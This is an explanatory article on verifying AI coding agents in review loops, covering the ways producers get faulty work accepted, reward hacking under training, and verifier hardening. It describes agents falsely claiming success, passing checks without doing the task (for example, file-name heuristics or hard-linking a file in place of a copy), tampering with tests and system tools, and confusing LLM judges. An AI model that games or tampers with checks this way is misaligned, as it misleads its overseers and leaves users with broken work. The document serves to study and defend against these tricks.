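For ordinary software, the expectation can come from tests that the project's developers wrote. When Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository, two models completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. The tests protected older features and revealed some names and conventions that later requests relied on. In a separate experiment, the harness sent the producer the message "verification failed" whenever the hidden tests for a request failed, and allowed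 one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. For two models studied more closely, one round that named the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

The course slides apply the same principle to disagreements between the two agents. If the reviewer claims there is a bug, someone has to reproduce it. If it says a test is missing, the producer adds the test or points to an existing one, and the reviewer checks that in the next round. But if they disagree about whether the request rests on a wrong assumption, the work stops and a person decides. In the shop's case, that could be as simple as asking for one old invoice with the correct total.

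## Can the producer satisfy the verifier without doing the task?

A producer can get faulty work accepted in three ways. Its account can mislead the verifier. In the shop's case, the producer could report that it had moved every order when it hadn't. The work can also pass a check without serving the check's purpose, as it would if the producer deleted the 37 stranded orders so that the query returned zero. Or the producer can change the evidence the check relies on. For example, its script could alter the backup that the verifier uses for comparison.

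None of this requires intent to deceive. An agent may believe its own report, and a badly written script can damage a backup by accident. But if developers train the producer on the verifier's verdicts, training can reinforce behavior that first passed by accident.

### Misleading accounts

LLM judges are poor at noticing when an agent wrongly claims success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five models as judges on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. It measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. No judge scored above 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5, even though the judges were given the full correct specification of the task, which was more than the agent had.

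The judges also penalised agents for admitting failure. In pairs of one false claim of success and one admitted failure, they found the admitted failure more suspicious roughly 70% to 82% of the time. The named judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

These judges worked from records of the attempts. In a shared environment, a verifier can look at the result, so it doesn't have to decide whether to believe the producer's report. VeriCUA does this by reading stored files and databases.

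### Passing the check but missing its purpose

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three models to pass the tests of 1,860 command-line tasks without solving the tasks. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code, but they did this on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they did it on 47 of 89. An LLM judge decided which passes were illegitimate. People checked the first 49 tasks it flagged and agreed with it on all of them.

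In one task, an agent had to write a script that detects failing disks. Its script ignored the diagnostic data and based its health reports on file names such as "healthy_ssd". In another task, the agent had to copy a disk image but only gave the existing file a second name. The verifier compared the contents under the two names, which always matched because both names referred to the same file. A user would discover the problem only after changing the original and finding that the backup had changed too.

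That audit shows what agents can do when asked to cheat, but not how often they cheat unprompted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reviews a Qwen model's unprompted behavior when repairing code. In 30% of the attempts, the model fitted its patch too closely to the tests it could see. These patches passed the official tests less often than the average attempt (52% compared with 60%), perhaps because the model did this more on hard tasks.

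### Altered evidence

A shared environment can make altered evidence a bigger problem. If the verifier runs tests, programs or queries on the producer's machine, it relies on things the producer could have changed.

*The Verification Horizon* reports tampering with tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the software that runs the evaluation in 8.3%. These attempts passed only 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, so neither kind of tampering seems to have been effective, probably partly because the team had already closed several known loopholes.

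Altered evidence can look like a direct observation. One task in the audit by Zeng and colleagues was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. One agent replaced the program that reports the available resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. A verifier that ran this program on the live machine would see the expected resolutions, but the output would be text the producer had written.

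The trajectory would help here because it contains the command that replaced the program. A verifier that can see the environment but not the trajectory is harder to mislead with words, but easier to fool by tampering with the machine.

### What happens when verdicts become rewards

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks and adjust it to make the rewarded behavior more likely. If the reward is a verifier's approval, the model learns to do whatever the verifier approves of.

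Suppose a producer solves 30% of its tasks when it works normally. In one attempt out of 100, it uses a trick that always passes the verifier but never solves the task. The verifier makes no other mistakes. In 1,000 attempts, it accepts 297 of the 990 normal ones and all 10 that use the trick. The developers then train the next version to imitate the accepted attempts, so it uses the trick in 10 out of 307 attempts, or about 3%. They repeat this with each new version:

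| Rounds of training | Attempts using the trick | Accepted | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 3% | 32% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 5 | 81% | 86% | 6% |

A developer who sees only the acceptance rate would conclude that training is going very well. The example leaves out that real training also improves normal work, which slows the spread of the trick. How fast the trick spreads depends mostly on how hard the tasks are. If the producer solved 90% of its tasks normally, the trick would account for less than 2% of attempts after five rounds. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the producer can't yet do, where training is also most useful.

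*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small model trained on school mathematics. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and its training rewarded the answers it accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

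In the letters used earlier, with a for accuracy and d and f for the shares of faulty and correct work that the verifier rejects, Zhou's formula is

acceptance rate = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here, the producer's accuracy, a, hardly changed, but the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, 1 − d, rose from 65% to 91%. Acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a, so a producer that is usually right can gain little extra acceptance by exploiting its verifier.

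The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges from other developers. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, passed 44% of the wrong answers before this training and 55% after it. Telling a judge to solve the problem and compare answers didn't help much either, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the producer's, it accepted only 1.2%. This strongly supports having a verifier write down its expected result first, although that works only if the verifier can solve the problem.

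*The Verification Horizon* found a similar problem in code repair. During training, the Qwen model learned to obtain passes through shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair online. The team then added a monitor that read each trajectory and reduced the reward for known shortcuts. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
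| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer tasks in total but solved many more without a shortcut, so ranking them by raw pass rate would have put the worse model first. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the monitor that penalised shortcuts also counted them. Any shortcut it doesn't recognise would appear in the table as a solution without a shortcut. The team tries to limit this by having another agent read recent trajectories and add new shortcuts to the list.

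A repair copied from the original project may still be correct, so passing it isn't necessarily a mistake for someone who only wants the patch. But passing it harms training, because the model learns to find existing answers instead of solving problems.

How the verifier inspects the work also matters. In the team's experiments with web pages, judges that worked from code and screenshots rewarded longer code, so the model wrote more and more of it. A judge that watched recordings of clicks and other actions in a real browser didn't have this effect. An agent trained against the verifier for the benchmark *Gaia2* (2026) learned to confuse the verifier's LLM judge with complicated code-like text, until researchers added a check on the style of the agent's output.

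A review loop alone doesn't retrain the producer, but Zhou found the same gap without any training when a judge picked the best of many attempts. If a company later trains its producer on work the reviewer accepted, the reviewer's verdicts become rewards.

### How developers train verifiers

OpenAI trained Codex to review code as a separate task from writing it. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe the training data, but they say the trained reviewer makes fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. They also keep the reviewer separate from the automatic checks that provide rewards for writing code. Those checks can use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in ordinary use often has to guess what the developer intended. A producer trained too hard to satisfy one verifier might also learn to write overcautious or stylised code, which would make later review harder.

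The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to write code that its own review passes. The team can't measure this directly. Instead, they compare how often review comments lead to changes in code by Codex (46%, as reported earlier) and in code by people (53%), and they see no serious weakening of the review. But neither rate includes faults that the review misses, and a model that had learned to pass its own review would produce faults of that kind.

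Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the OpenHands critic of March 2026 on real use, as described in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They divided about 38,000 conversations between users and coding agents into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares itself finished. Their main measure of success was "code survival", the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change. Only 4% of the segments had this label. To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 mark each segment for 24 features, such as skipped tests or a frustrated user, then trained a small model to predict both the features and survival.

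The critic predicted whether all of a segment's code would survive with an AUROC of 0.69. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts scored 0.45 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. On 148 SWE-bench tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed, choosing the attempt the critic scored highest gave a correct result 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The critic takes about one second per segment, whereas o3 took 17 seconds to mark the features.

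An AUROC of 0.69 is useful for choosing between attempts but weak for deciding whether work is correct. Code can also survive because nobody has noticed its fault. The critic reads the trajectory without inspecting the final state, so a misleading account might influence it. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) says that users can have an agent refine its work using the critic's score, which creates some pressure to raise the score instead of improving the work. The paper warns that relying on the score alone could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing the intended task.

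Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, studied reinforcement learning for verifiers that judge code without running it. They used 50,000 lists of two to five solutions to programming-competition problems, each with only one fully correct solution. They rewarded the verifier for choosing that solution, which they had identified by running all the programs in advance.

The best verifier, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), chose correctly in 88% of lists with new problems, compared with 32% for guessing. It still chose correctly in 84% when wrong solutions were altered to look better and correct ones to look worse. Its accuracy fell to 67% when the wrong solutions passed 70% to 90% of the tests.

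The researchers also tested which parts of the training were worth their cost. Room for long reasoning helped the largest verifier most. Training that verifier on a fixed set of examples, instead of new attempts by the current model, lowered its score by about 7 points on average but cost a fifth as much. The same change lowered the smallest verifier's score by 23 points.

These results don't show that such a verifier would work in a review loop. Each training list included one correct solution, but a verifier in a loop may see only one piece of work and must reject it if it's faulty. The programs were also short. The researchers measured how well their verifiers ranked solutions instead of using them to train a producer, so it remains unknown how the verifiers would perform against a producer trained to satisfy them.

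### Hardening a verifier without rejecting good work

A stricter verifier is better only if it still accepts correct work. Zeng and colleagues first moved the verifier to a separate machine and copied only the producer's expected outputs to it. One agent, with access to the verifier's code, then tried to pass without solving the task. When it succeeded, another agent repaired the verifier, and the cycle repeated for up to 15 rounds.

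Each repair had to pass three checks before the system accepted it. An agent reviewed whether the repair changed what the task required, the system replayed known correct solutions, and an agent solved the task from scratch. The last check matters because the known solutions may all be similar. In one task, all 11 known solutions passed after a repair, but the repair left out a file that a new, correct solution needed.

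The agents that did the hardening used GPT-5.6-Luna, and the researchers tested the results with stronger models. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

| Verifier | Normal attempts that pass | Attempts to cheat that pass | Same, when the cheater can read the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| On a separate machine | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
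| After hardening | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After hardening without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The three checks were worthwhile, because without them cheating fell modestly further but about a fifth of normal attempts stopped passing. Hardening reduced the pass rate for normal attempts more on another collection of tasks, SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

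The last column shows that an agent that could read the verifier's code and tried to cheat still succeeded in most attempts, even against the hardened verifier. Hiding the code helps, but a review loop can't hide everything, because the producer learns from a useful finding which probe failed. The verifier should therefore try a few new inputs after each repair, as the shop's verifier did when it compared the number of orders with the backup.

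Benchmark builders harden their verifiers in similar ways. For *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the developers attacked their own verifiers and tested every new check against the attack and the reference solutions. A solution gets no credit if its tests don't run. For upgrade tasks, the verifier queries the running program for its version, because a configuration file could show the expected version even if the program hadn't been upgraded. *Gaia2* tests its verifier on correct solutions that the researchers have altered, knowing whether each change keeps the solution valid.

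### What the safeguards cost

Tests that the producer can't edit protect against tampering, but some tasks require new or changed tests. The harness can let the producer propose such changes and have the verifier or a person approve them, which takes time. Moving the tests to a separate machine requires someone to specify which files to copy. Copying too many files may bring along altered evidence, and leaving out a needed file makes correct work fail.

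Gathering its own evidence protects the verifier against misleading accounts from the producer. The producer could also alter the evidence, so the verifier needs its own copies of the tools it uses and has to run some checks on a clean machine. Checking this way is slower, and the clean machine may lack a service that the work needs.

Tying the verdict to a snapshot of the machine protects only against changes made after the review. The snapshot doesn't include outside services, and if the producer tampered with the machine before the snapshot, it will contain the tampering too.

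People also need to check a random sample of accepted work, because none of the automatic safeguards can show which faults the verifier systematically misses. In the training example, about 3% of the accepted results are wrong before the first round of training. Someone who inspects 50 accepted results at random then has an 81% chance of seeing at least one wrong result, and after one round the chance is over 99%. A person checking a small sample can therefore catch a trick while it is still rare, if they recognise it.

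Proving that a verifier is reliable takes much more work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its acceptances are wrong, someone would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, that takes 100 hours, and some verdicts take longer to check, like the review comment that took Trębacz an hour. It would be sensible to sample more often after a change of model or verifier, and to add checks where a mistake would do serious damage. Rejections need sampling too, or nobody will notice if the verifier keeps rejecting correct work.

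Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start treating a clean review as a guarantee. Checking a sample of the work that passed review gives people a regular reason to keep looking and shows them how often a clean review is wrong.

### Can enough iteration make the code trustworthy?

One objection applies to review loops in general, however robust the verifier is. Each round removes the faults that the loop's checks can detect and leaves the others. No specification captures everything people want from a real program, so a program can pass every check and still not do what they intended. More rounds may even favor work whose faults the checks miss. On this view, people have to understand the important code themselves.

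The argument is especially strong for research code. Suppose an agent writes an experiment comparing two training methods, and a scoring mistake favors one of them. The tests pass because the data flows through the program correctly. The researchers will probably investigate if the favored method looks bad, but if it looks good, they may publish the result, and the mistake can influence later work. Rerunning the experiment with the same code reproduces the error.

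A good loop doesn't have to repeat the same checks. A verifier can write new probes, calculate a result by a different method, or compare the program with real data, and each of these can expose faults that earlier rounds missed. Ordinary use also reveals errors, which developers can turn into new tests. People also overlook bugs, even in code they have read carefully, and they can't read everything that agents now write. The fair comparison is therefore between a loop with some human checks and the review that people would have time to do.

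That reply is convincing for software whose faults show up in use and are easy to repair. It is much weaker when a fault would stay hidden or do damage before anyone could respond, as with a safety test that wrongly clears an AI system for release. Then a person should understand at least the code that produces the decisive result, even if agents have reviewed it many times.
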